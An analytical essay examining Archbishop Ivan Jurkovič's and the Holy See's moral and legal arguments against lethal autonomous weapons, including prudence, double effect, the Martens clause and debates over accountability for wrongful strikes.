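# Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič's moral arguments against lethal autonomous weapons

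## Who is Archbishop Jurkovič, and what did he say about autonomous weapons?

Ivan Jurkovič (born 1952) is a Slovenian archbishop and a career diplomat of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. A canon lawyer by training, he joined the Vatican's diplomatic service in 1984 and served as nuncio, the papal equivalent of an ambassador, in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia. Pope Francis appointed him Permanent Observer to the United Nations in Geneva in February 2016 and moved him to Canada as nuncio in June 2021. In Geneva he argued for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. His objections were mainly moral. He held that nobody should hand a machine the decision to kill, that no one would be accountable for the results, and that these weapons would make war less humane and easier to start and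 would lead to an arms race.

The Holy See takes part in diplomacy as a state does. It has no vote at the United Nations, which explains the title "observer", but it is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States add protocols to this 1980 treaty to ban or restrict particular weapons. The parties began discussing LAWS in Geneva in 2014, at informal meetings of experts. In 2016, according to Crux, a Catholic news site, they agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to consider the legal and ethical questions.

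### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition Jurkovič's audience knew best came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which applies the term to any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. As Crux pointed out, this definition is broad enough to include the land mine, which has no computer. It excludes drones whose remote pilots pick the targets, although press coverage often blurs this distinction. In a 2019 Catholic News Service report on Jurkovič, for example, Liam McIntyre listed military drones among "killer robots" and then noted that people still operate most of them.

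In a paper of April 2015, the Holy See's Permanent Observer Mission in Geneva, which Jurkovič headed, defined autonomous weapons narrowly, as armed systems capable of "innovating", that is, of adopting behaviour that their user neither foresaw nor prescribed. This definition excludes land mines. The mission wanted a broader ban, however, covering any weapon that combined lethal force with a possible loss of effective control, whether or not it was fully autonomous. Alice de La Rochefoucauld and Stefano Saldi reprinted this and the mission's other main papers in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2017), a booklet from a Catholic foundation in Geneva.

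A year later the mission moved back towards the usual definition and proposed three questions to ask of any armed robot: how much human supervision it has and for how long, how predictable its behaviour is, and how well anyone knows the place where it operates, including who is there and what might happen. The mission was willing to call human control "significant" if a person could switch off the autonomous mode at any time, the area was closed, and both the area and all the possible behaviours were known. So the Holy See was not objecting to every machine that acts on its own, and some weapons that meet the Red Cross definition could arguably pass its test.

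Two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, come up in nearly all of these texts. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage expected. Suppose an ammunition truck is parked beside a clinic. Distinction allows a soldier to aim at the truck but not the clinic. Under proportionality, the soldier must also judge whether the likely deaths in the clinic would be excessive for the military advantage of destroying the truck, although there is no common unit for comparing the two.

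### The case he inherited

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, Jurkovič's predecessor, opened the Holy See's case on 13 May 2014, at the first CCW meeting on the subject. The full text is in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi*. Tomasi asked whether well-programmed machines could "truly replace humans in decisions over life and death" and answered no. Even a weapon that technically complied with distinction and proportionality would fall short, he said, because no human would be meaningfully involved in the killing. He also warned of an "accountability vacuum", said that the technology "makes war too easy", and predicted that other countries would copy whatever the large states built. Tomasi had outlined nearly all of Jurkovič's later arguments two years before Jurkovič arrived.

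The mission's paper of April 2015 explained the philosophy behind its position. It drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas for the idea of prudence, the virtue of applying general principles well to particular cases. It also drew on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas for the idea that moral responsibility begins in meeting another person face to face. The mission ended the paper with three risks, which it called "deresponsabilization, dehumanization and depolitization". Depolitization means that political leaders, dazzled by machines they can't keep up with, might stop making decisions.

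### Four speeches, 2016 to 2019

Jurkovič had held the post for less than two months when he first spoke on LAWS, on 11 April 2016. He was presenting a working paper that the mission had dated four days earlier, and much of the speech repeats the paper word for word. He added an argument for acting early. States had regulated nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines only after "grave human tragedies", he said, and this time they should prohibit the weapon before anyone used it. He also told the delegates that advanced weapons offer no protection against attackers with crude methods who are willing to die, so LAWS would bring "false security". In this short speech, Jurkovič objected that LAWS leave the decision of life or death to a machine, but he did not explain what is wrong with that. The explanation, which concerns proportionality and the limits of rules, is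 in the working paper.

He supplied it two years later, in a speech to the GGE on 9 April 2018. The speech, which Crux quoted at length, is the fullest of the four. He said that judging whether an attack is legitimate had become "too nuanced to be entrusted to a machine", and that a machine would be helpless when faced with a moral dilemma or a question of double effect. Under the principle of double effect, an act with a foreseen bad effect can be permissible if the harm is not intended and there is a proportionate reason for allowing it. He asked for "traceability" in the use of force, so that investigators could identify the people responsible. He described the idea of war by machines as a sign of "a dangerous lack of confidence in the human person".

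Little of this wording was new. The remark about dilemmas and double effect closely follows a sentence in the 2015 paper. The demand for traceability resembles a line by Dominique Lambert, a philosopher at the University of Namur who wrote the main essays in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's booklet. The phrase about confidence in the human person, the warning about a world left to autonomous systems, and the closing appeal for dialogue instead of an arms race all come from the booklet's editorial, by Father Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, both of the mission. Tomasi had already said in 2014 that moral reasoning is more than "a collection of algorithms".

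Jurkovič changed the meaning of one of the passages he borrowed. Abi Ghanem and Saldi had criticized the claim that robots might fight a more moral and humane war than people do, calling it a lure. Jurkovič's version leaves out the promise of a humane war and refers instead to a lure of "dominance". The edit matters because it removed from that sentence the Holy See's reply to probably the most serious claim that defenders of LAWS make, that machines could behave better than frightened or vengeful soldiers.

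On 22 November 2018 Jurkovič addressed the annual meeting of the CCW's parties. Crux reported a more diplomatic speech, which reviewed the proposals then in circulation. He said they had in common the need for a multilateral approach and for keeping the human person "at the heart of decisions exerting injurious or lethal force". The word "injurious" extends the concern beyond killing. He also reworked a sentence from April, when he had said that LAWS would make warfare "even more inhumane". He now said that warfare would become "more detached from human agency", which is a different objection and would still apply to a weapon that reduced civilian deaths.

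Jurkovič returned to the theme of agency when he spoke to the GGE on 26 March 2019. McIntyre quoted him as saying that taking human agency out of the "moral equation" is a problem for ethics and also for the foundation of law, including humanitarian law. He asked how autonomous weapons could respond to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and protects people in situations that no treaty covers. The preamble of the CCW repeats it, so Jurkovič was now claiming that LAWS violate a standard that the states he was addressing had already accepted.

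On 3 August 2021 the mission warned the GGE about swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones and about self-learning weapons that might end up attacking civilians, as Catholic News Service's *Vatican* (2021) reported. This statement is easy to credit to Jurkovič by mistake, but he had been nuncio to Canada for two months by then.

The shared wording probably comes from ordinary diplomatic practice, in which a mission's staff draft statements, its head delivers them, and continuity with earlier statements is valued. The speeches are therefore good evidence of the Holy See's position but weak evidence of Jurkovič's own reasoning. The mission's papers often contain the reasons behind a terse line in his speeches. He represented those reasons, but he may not have thought of them himself or have put them the same way.

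### The Catholic teaching behind the speeches

No pope or council had addressed LAWS when the mission began its work. De La Rochefoucauld acknowledged this in his introduction to the documents, but held that the general principles of Catholic social teaching were enough to answer most of the questions. The most basic principle is the dignity of the person. Catholics believe that God made every human being in his own image, so a person's worth does not depend on usefulness, nationality or conduct, and an enemy soldier has as much worth as anyone else. Abi Ghanem and Saldi applied this principle to LAWS, arguing that to a machine a human being is "only a set of numbers", one interchangeable object among others.

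The mission also drew on three texts from the 1960s, when the Church was responding to nuclear weapons. The 2015 paper cites paragraph 17 of *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII's 1963 encyclical (a pope's formal teaching letter), on the inhumanity of a society founded only on relations of power. It uses the passage to support the view that people show their humanity by holding back force they could use. The 2016 paper cites paragraph 81 of *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 document on the Church in the modern world, for the idea that peace must grow from mutual trust and not from the terror of weapons. It also quotes Paul VI's address to the United Nations in October 1965. Paul VI said that modern weapons do damage before anyone fires them, because they cause nightmares and distrust and use up money meant for useful work. The mission thought that living under machines able to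 choose their victims would have a similar effect.

Hardly any of this is recognisable in the speeches. The 2016 speech does not mention God, scripture, a pope or the council. Jurkovič did use the sentence about peace and mutual trust, but without quotation marks or a reference, so a delegate could have taken it for his own. In the passages of the 2018 speeches that Crux quoted, the only identifiably Catholic idea is double effect, which he introduced as the "so-called" principle. This is sensible before an audience of states with many religions and none, and it means that the arguments have to persuade without the theology. A listener who does not believe that God made human beings in his image can still doubt that machines can weigh civilian deaths.

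### Just war theory and Pope Leo XIV

The mission also relied on the Church's just war tradition, whose standing has since become uncertain. Just war theory sets moral conditions for the use of force before, during and after a war. Before a war, the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* requires that the aggressor's damage be lasting, grave and certain, that all other means have proved impractical or ineffective, that there be serious prospects of success, and that fighting not produce evils graver than the one it is meant to remove. Aquinas also required a legitimate authority and a right intention. During a war, the main requirements are distinction and proportionality. The conditions for the aftermath are less settled, but they concern a peace that both sides can accept. In 2015 the mission addressed all three stages, arguing that LAWS would make wars more likely to break out, that they could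 not be trusted to apply the rules of combat, and that victors who kept them overhead would hang a "robotized sword of Damocles" above the defeated.

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical mainly about artificial intelligence. In the Politico article *Pope moves to clarify when wars are justified*, Roberts (2026) quotes the encyclical's judgement that just war theory has "all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and is "now outdated". Roberts also reports that Leo told journalists days later that "the notion of a just war no longer applies", since those who developed it could not have imagined modern weapons. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for human development, was therefore faithful to the text when he told an audience in Sofia on 17 November 2026 that the pope considers the theory superseded.

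Czerny said that Leo keeps the right of legitimate defence "in the strictest sense", so Leo's position is not pacifist, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, al presentar «Magnifica humanitas» en Bulgaria* (2026). The same article reports that the sentence "there is no just war", which some headlines attributed to the pope, does not appear in the encyclical. Senior churchmen disagree about how far the change should go. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, wants the Church to reformulate just war doctrine, not abandon it, as InfoVaticana's *Gallagher defiende la doctrina de la guerra justa* (2026) reports. Cardinal Robert McElroy, in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, welcomes the tradition's decline. In 2015 the mission had complained that people sometimes used "the theory of a just war" to justify immoral conflicts, which is very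 close to Leo's objection.

This seems to do little damage to the case against LAWS. Distinction and proportionality are now rules of treaty law and bind states whatever the Church decides about the theory that helped shape them. Anyone fighting in strict defence of a country still has to decide whom to shoot at and how many bystander deaths to accept, so the question of whether a machine can make those judgements remains. The argument that LAWS make wars easier to start probably becomes stronger, since fewer wars are permissible on Leo's view. Arguments like the one Jurkovič made in April 2018, that a state must weigh any armed intervention and check its "legitimacy, legality and conformity with its purposes", are more vulnerable because they presuppose an agreed moral test for interventions. If the older criteria no longer supply that test, the Church will have to say in more detail what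 strict defence allows.

The Holy See's diplomats have so far avoided the difficulty. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), they kept out of the just war debate and argued from humanitarian law in the working paper they submitted to the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the same week as Czerny's talk. They wrote that applying the principles of distinction and proportionality takes human virtues that no machine can exercise.

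## Why does he hold that a machine cannot be given the decision to kill?

The human virtue that matters most to this argument is prudence. Jurkovič held that nobody can apply the law of war well without judging the particular situation, and that machines can't make that kind of judgement. He never set out the whole argument in one place, but his speech of April 2018 and the mission's papers of 2015 and 2016 together supply it:

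1. To kill lawfully and ethically in war, someone has to judge how general rules apply to a particular situation.
2. That judgement takes prudence, which sometimes means departing from the letter of a rule to keep its spirit.
3. A machine can only follow rules, even if it rewrites them, so it lacks prudence.
4. Nobody may hand the decision to kill to something that lacks the judgement it requires.
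5. So nobody may hand the decision to kill to a machine.

Step 4 is implicit in the texts. Critics mostly dispute step 3, or deny that using an autonomous weapon hands the decision to the machine.

### Judges and rules

In the 2015 paper, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprinted, the mission said that anyone applying a law has to work out both what the law is for and which features of the people and the situation matter to it. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint may fire on anyone who approaches with a rifle, and a teenager walks up holding one by the barrel to hand it in. The wording of the rule would allow them to shoot, but a prudent soldier would see that the rule exists to stop attacks and would hold fire. The mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules in such cases.

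The mission compared the decision to kill to the work of a judge. Judges decide what sort of act the facts amount to, fill gaps in the law, settle conflicts between norms and clarify vague terms. The mission held that no set of formal algorithms could adequately reproduce this work. A year later it asked whether it would be "legitimate or even possible" to replace a judge in court with a machine. The comparison suits a planned air strike, where commanders may have hours to think and lawyers to consult. It suits a firefight less well, because a soldier with two seconds to react does not hear both sides or give reasons that a higher court can review, as a judge does.

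The mission anticipated the reply that machines can learn. It objected in 2015 that nobody knows how to specify which past situations a learning machine should treat as relevant to its future behaviour, and in 2016 that a machine able to reprogram itself "would still follow the rules". The 2016 objection is probably the weakest step in the argument. Alan Turing answered a similar objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by distinguishing rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works. A human brain may well obey laws of behaviour in every detail, yet we don't conclude that people lack judgement. A neural network likewise follows fixed arithmetic, but its developers train it on examples and may never write a rule about rifles or teenagers. Its computing by rules therefore doesn't show that it acts only by applying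 rules of conduct.

The mission's papers are also in tension with each other. In 2015 it defined the weapons it feared by their capacity to "innovate", and in 2016 it said that machines lack the creativity to step outside a rule. Jurkovič's 2018 warning about systems that manage questions of life and death "rigidly or randomly" suggests how the two complaints might fit together. On this view, a machine either applies its rules stiffly or departs from them blindly, and neither is prudence. The position is coherent, but it needs an argument that a machine could never depart from a rule in the right way. Neither he nor the mission supplied one that covers machines trained on examples.

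### A strike near a clinic

Jurkovič gave applying the principle of double effect as an example of a task beyond machines. A commander directing rocket attacks on a town might, for instance, have stopped at a house forty metres from a clinic. A missile would almost certainly kill him and probably kill two patients. Moral theologians usually give the principle four conditions, and a machine could help with some of them far more than with others.

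| Condition | In this case | What a machine could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not wrong in itself | Attacking an enemy commander is lawful in war | The probability that the man is the commander |
| The attacker intends only the good effect | The attacker wants to stop the rockets and would be glad if the patients survived | Nothing from its sensors, since this is a fact about the attacker |
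| The harm is not the means to the good effect | The strike would work just as well if the clinic were empty | A model of cause and effect, but not knowledge of the attacker's plan |
| There is a proportionate reason | Stopping the rockets has to justify two probable deaths | Estimates of the deaths and of the attacks prevented, but no neutral scale for comparing them |

Now suppose that an attacker fires the same missile at the same moment, but chooses that moment because deaths in the clinic would terrify the town. The same people die and the missile's sensors record the same data. Double effect forbids this second strike because the attacker is using the patients' deaths. The mission had this role of intent in mind in 2015, when it wrote that robotics can't easily capture the notion.

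In both versions, though, a person picked the target and intended the killing. Autonomy makes a difference when nobody has picked the target. In *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States wrote that autonomous functions can be used to select specific targets the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. Suppose an operator sends such a weapon over the district to search for rocket commanders, and it finds this one beside the clinic. The operator meant to kill commanders and foresaw that civilians might die somewhere, but nobody weighed these two patients' lives against killing this commander.

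Double effect supports Jurkovič most strongly here. A defender of the weapon could reply that the operator can weigh harm against benefit beforehand, by setting a limit on the civilian deaths to accept for each commander. But that limit is a rule, and whoever set it may not have foreseen the case. For example, the clinic may be the only one within a day's walk, so wrecking it would kill many more people over the following months. The mission's 2016 conditions for significant human control would deal with much of this problem, because they include a closed area with known contents and the operator would therefore know about the clinic.

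### Could a better machine answer him?

The mission asked two questions when it asked whether replacing a judge was "legitimate or even possible", and Jurkovič's speeches do not separate the answers. He said in April 2018, as Crux reported, that a machine would be "ineffective when facing moral dilemmas", which is a claim about performance that better machines could refute. In the same speech he described the weapons as "non-conscious and non-responsible", which is a claim about agency and could still hold for a machine that outperformed every soldier. Tomasi had separated the two more carefully in 2014, when he said that programming a weapon to comply with the law, "even if possible", would not be enough.

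The claim about performance is less plausible now than it was in 2015, when it was reasonable to doubt that software could interpret a vague instruction or notice what was unusual about a situation. The general-purpose AI models of 2026 routinely do both. Given a written description of the teenager at the checkpoint, such a model can explain why the purpose of the rule is a reason not to shoot. It can also set out the considerations in the clinic case, including those about intention.

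This doesn't show that a weapon could make the same judgements in combat, where it has to rely on a bad camera image while the enemy tries to deceive it. *The Neanderthal and the Terminator* (Independent Catholic News, 2026) reports that the defence company Scout AI has publicly demonstrated a strike mission that AI agents carried out from start to finish, and that its chief executive calls such agents "way better and faster and smarter" across the whole process of finding and attacking a target. But recognising that a strike shouldn't go ahead is a different skill from completing one.

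Proportionality is also hard to test, because there is no agreed list of right answers. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. Developers could train a model on the verdicts of experienced commanders and test it on new cases. If the model agreed with the commanders about as often as they agreed with one another, the claim that proportionality is "too nuanced" for a machine would be very weak. The model would also have learned any mistakes the commanders share.

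The United States made the main government case that autonomy helps civilians. Its working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), is dated six days before Jurkovič's speech and went to the same session of the GGE. It lists five benefits:

- munitions that destroy or disarm themselves
- software that helps commanders notice civilians
- better estimates of what a strike will do
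- more accurate automated targeting
- less need for troops to shoot back at once in self-defence

The American officials reported that software already produced estimates in minutes that had once taken hours or days. To show how accuracy had improved, they cited the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. They also argued that robots sent ahead of a patrol let soldiers acting in self-defence wait and take precautions. They concluded that states should encourage this innovation rather than stigmatize or ban it.

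Much of this evidence concerns weapons that Jurkovič wasn't objecting to. People chose the bridge as a target, and software that sorts surveillance video still leaves the decision to a person. The examples closest to LAWS are the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions detect and attack individual armoured vehicles, and the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells. Both attack military hardware, which is easier to tell from civilian objects than a fighter is from a farmer, and neither has to weigh a commander's death against a patient's.

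The American paper is a good argument against banning autonomous functions in general, which the mission hadn't asked for, but a weak one for letting weapons select people near civilians. It does show a difficulty in Jurkovič's position, however. If such a weapon killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do, the claim about performance would count in its favour, and he would have to reject the weapon on the ground of agency alone.

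### Human agency and the Martens clause

In March 2019 Jurkovič put the claim about agency in legal terms by asking about the "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" in the Martens clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed the clause when the Hague conference could not agree on the status of civilians who fight an occupying army. Jurkovič's question connects the clause to prudence. Combatants still have obligations in situations the written rules don't cover, and a machine that can only follow written rules would have no guidance there.

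This is weaker as a legal argument. The clause binds states and the people who fight for them, and a rifle cannot respond to the principles of humanity either. Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause can ban a weapon by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology, yet found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in international law. Two days after Jurkovič spoke, the United States (2019) submitted a paper describing humanitarian law as "a comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons. If that is right, the clause adds little, because existing rules already cover these weapons.

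There is evidence about public conscience, but it is hard to interpret. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had told the GGE the day before that machines able to take lives without human involvement were "morally repugnant", and in the *Secretary-General's message to Meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) he called this the prevailing sentiment across the world. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that 130 states supported a binding treaty by May 2026. That figure includes states that would regulate these weapons without banning all of them, and a government's position is not the same as its public's conscience. Abi Ghanem and Saldi worried in their editorial that the technological augmentation of soldiers could itself weaken public conscience.

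According to McIntyre, Jurkovič's larger claim in that speech was that law itself rests on human agency. Abi Ghanem and Saldi had called the human person the foundation of law in their editorial. They were arguing against giving robots legal personality, which they said confuses things with persons. Jurkovič's reasoning is plausibly that law addresses beings who can understand a command and choose whether to obey it. A machine can conform to the law of war without obeying it in that sense.

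One objection to Jurkovič's argument is that the law has long governed devices that kill without understanding anything. The American paper of 2018 mentions the 1907 Hague convention on submarine contact mines, which calls for mines that become harmless once they have served their purpose. That convention addresses the states that lay the mines, and the same approach could work for LAWS as long as some person remains answerable for what the weapons do. Jurkovič's worry has more force if governments start to treat the weapon as having made the decision.

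### Does the weapon itself need moral reasons?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a secular version of the same case in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argued first that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, so machines can't replicate it. This is close to the mission's argument from prudence, though it doesn't draw on Aquinas. They then argued that even if a machine could make decisions as good as a person's or better, something would still be missing, because the machine would not be acting for the right reasons.

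The philosophers compared autonomous weapons to a soldier who hates an ethnic group and enlists for the chance to kill its members legally. He shoots only lawful targets, yet his motives still seem to matter morally. The philosophers treated this as a real objection to autonomous weapons. They thought other considerations, such as saving enough lives, could outweigh it, but Jurkovič allowed no such trade-off.

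Michael Robillard replied in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the weapon is a genuine agent, people should treat it as responsible; otherwise, the real decisions belong to the people who designed and deployed it, and the weapon is a physical form of their collective choices. On this second view, the soldier who enlists out of hatred is a poor comparison, because he has bad reasons of his own, while the machine has none and the commander who sends it may have excellent ones.

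The United States has taken a similar position in diplomatic language. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) treats the key issue as whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Some Catholic writing suggests something similar. Craig Hesketh, who plainly dislikes these weapons, says in his *Independent Catholic News* commentary that they embody the brutality of human will and are "as 'merciless' as us".

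Robillard's dilemma is a problem for Jurkovič's wording. Jurkovič complained in 2016 that LAWS leave "the decision of life or death" to a machine, but the rest of his case implies that a machine cannot decide anything in the moral sense. The better objection would be that people use the weapon to bring about a death that nobody has decided on. For example, the operator who never knew about the clinic didn't decide to kill anyone there, and having a general good intention when activating the weapon doesn't seem to count as making that decision.

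### Choices and decisions

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who now holds Jurkovič's old post in Geneva, supplied much of the vocabulary that Jurkovič's argument lacked. Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, told the GGE that machines make only technical "choices", whereas human beings can also make a "decision". He took the distinction from Pope Francis's address to the G7 leaders that June. For Francis, a decision demands a "practical evaluation", and an ethical decision requires considering the outcome, the values at stake and the duties that follow from those values. This is prudence in plainer words. The distinction also removes the contradiction that Robillard pointed to, because on this account a weapon can select a target without deciding anything, and the wrong lies in substituting its choice for a human decision.

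*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial intelligence, restated the older argument, saying that LAWS lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making", the same words Jurkovič used in 2018. It also referred to machines that "can kill autonomously with precision", so the objection no longer seems to depend on the machines being inaccurate. The note also says that only the human person can be morally responsible.

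Pope Leo XIV relied on agency more openly in *Magnifica humanitas*. In paragraph 198, which the American bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), he wrote that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concluded that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. His argument does not depend on how well a machine performs. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a contributor's post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, also sets aside disputes about accuracy because the decision to end a life "requires a conscience".

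With these later texts, the argument holds even if machines improve, but they don't settle how specific the human decision has to be. Leo asks for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". In a March 2026 paper that Hesketh quotes, the US Department of Defense said that human judgement over force does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. Balestrero himself asked the GGE for more clarity about "appropriate control" and "human judgement".

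An operator who knows about the clinic and approves a strike on this commander has made a decision by any definition, even if the missile steers itself. Releasing a weapon over a whole city for a week is a much vaguer decision, and it is hard to see how it could count as a decision about the two patients. Word on Fire, an American Catholic media organisation, has published a commentary that supports Balestrero but suggests a partial ban depending on context. The mission's 2016 conditions would lead to roughly the same result.

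## Do autonomous weapons leave no one responsible and make war less humane?

If nobody decided to kill a particular person, it may also be hard to find anyone responsible for the death. Jurkovič warned in April 2016 of "strategies diluting or concealing true responsibilities", and the same worry led him to call for traceability, as Crux reported in 2018. Both times he concluded that there would be a "total lack of accountability".

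His mission was more careful in its 2016 working paper, where it wrote only of "a form of lack of accountability", than he was in his later speech, which described a total lack. In the 2015 paper in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's booklet, the mission wrote that final responsibility lies with the authority that put the weapon into action. It quoted the Latin maxim that whoever acts through another does the same as if he had acted himself. The maxim is one of the rules of law that Pope Boniface VIII added to the Church's legal code in 1298, so a canon lawyer like Jurkovič would know it well.

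These claims are in tension. If the authority that deploys a weapon is always responsible, someone is accountable for every wrongful strike, at least in principle. In 2015 the mission mostly worried that the authority could deny responsibility by blaming computer bugs, design faults or scrambled communications. So the accountability gap it described is largely that responsibility can be denied and is hard to prove.

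### One wrongful strike

Suppose a colonel sends a loitering weapon over twenty square kilometres of farmland to destroy lorries carrying rocket launchers. The weapon circles until it detects a target. Two hours later it hits a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes, which a competent human observer would have recognised, and kills five farm workers.

| Who | Possible defence | What would defeat it |
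|---|---|---|
| Commander | Tests had shown few errors, and nothing suggested this one | Evidence that she knew the area was full of farm lorries |
| Operator | He launched the weapon as ordered and had no chance to intervene | A warning on his screen that he ignored |
| Programmer | The error came from training data, and the manual stated the weapon's limits | Test results that she saw and did not report |
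| Manufacturer | The weapon met the army's specification, and the army approved it | Proof that the company hid a defect |
| State | Enemy jamming caused the strike, or it was a reasonable mistake | The weapon's own records, which the state holds |

If one of these defences is false, somebody is to blame, and investigators need evidence to show it. Jurkovič's demand for traceability fits this case well, but so does the reply in Filler's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) that an audit trail can "sharpen" accountability by supplying the evidence against a commander. A weapon could store the image of the lorry, its estimate that the pipes were launchers and the name of whoever authorised the launch. These records would be better evidence than investigators usually get from a frightened soldier's memory.

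Records don't help much if nobody outside the government sees them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a state could hold all the evidence needed to attribute an attack under international law and disclose none of it at home. It also describes a delay between authorising an attack and carrying it out, which lets a commander claim not to have known what the weapon then did. And a record may show that the software mistook pipes for launchers without showing why, so experts could still disagree about whether the programmer was careless.

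If the problem is proof, though, a ban isn't the only remedy. States could require tamper-proof records and give independent investigators access to them. Jurkovič would also need to show that these measures could never be enough, or that states would never agree to them.

### Could everyone be innocent?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, made a much stronger claim than the Holy See's mission did. He argued that there may be nobody it is fair to blame for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI is not mistaken about the facts and has its own reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

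Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. He compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander's orders influence the machine but do not determine what it does, so blaming her would be unfair too. As for the machine, Sparrow thought that punishment requires suffering of a kind that people could take seriously, and he doubted that machines would ever be capable of it.

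He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be blamed. He also held that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so using a weapon that typically makes this impossible is wrong. He argued that armies treat their enemies "like vermin" if they don't grant them at least this much, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed a person and why.

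Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that act on their own reasons, so it covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He accepted that a commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as she is for artillery shells that land off target. The strike on the pipe lorry seems to fall under her responsibility in this way, because the weapon misclassified an image and had no purposes of its own. Machines that act on their own reasons were a distant prospect in 2007. AI agents that plan a whole attack are closer to that description, though it is still disputed whether they have ends of their own in Sparrow's sense.

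Sparrow's position also conflicts with the mission's maxim that the deploying authority is responsible in every case, because he thought that holding the officer responsible could be a serious injustice. Jurkovič's phrase "total lack of accountability" resembles Sparrow's view, but the reasons in his mission's papers support only the weaker claim.

### Who could answer for the strike?

The most direct reply to Sparrow is that the commander had control because she chose whether to launch. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) adds that she could foresee errors, since anyone who activates an autonomous weapon knows it may make them. This is convincing if she took a reckless risk. If the risk was reasonable, for instance because pilots make the same mistake more often, it is less clear what she did wrong. Perhaps the deaths were then an accident, as they sometimes are with ordinary weapons, and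 the right response is compensation rather than blame.

Lawyers have also turned to command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) explained that the doctrine doesn't fit autonomous weapons because it concerns a relationship between people. It also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot have the necessary guilty mind. A commander also cannot discipline a weapon or send it to trial.

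Some lawyers answer that the forbidden act is enough to make a commander liable, since a commander can be liable even when a subordinate has an excuse such as mental illness. Spadaro replied that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. She argued that the doctrine still applies to a commander whose operators or programmers use the weapon to commit a crime. The colonel could also be guilty in her own right if she launched the weapon knowing that it would hit farm lorries.

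Mere carelessness is harder to prosecute because most war crimes require intent and knowledge. A careless colonel might face military discipline but escape a war crimes charge. The same is true of a careless human gunner, so this part of the gap is not unique to LAWS. Spadaro cites another lawyer, K. J. Heller, who thinks the whole problem is overstated.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) argues against looking for a single culprit. Armies already distribute responsibility through the chain of command, so the weapon's creators and its civilian and military superiors can share the blame. But Jurkovič objected to the "dilution" of responsibility, and sharing it can dilute it. Schulzke's solution works only if sharing responsibility for a strike does not reduce each person's blame, just as two people who push a boulder onto a road together may each be fully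 to blame.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that an officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, in exchange for the prestige of the post. This is close to the mission's maxim and would at least tell the farm workers' relatives who is responsible. Consent makes the arrangement fairer to the officer, but a government could still scapegoat a junior officer without holding the people who bought the weapon responsible.

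Making the state liable avoids this problem. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for serious harm that their autonomous weapons cause, even when no individual has committed a crime. The relatives wouldn't have to prove what the colonel was thinking, but they might get money without the explanation that Sparrow thought they were owed.

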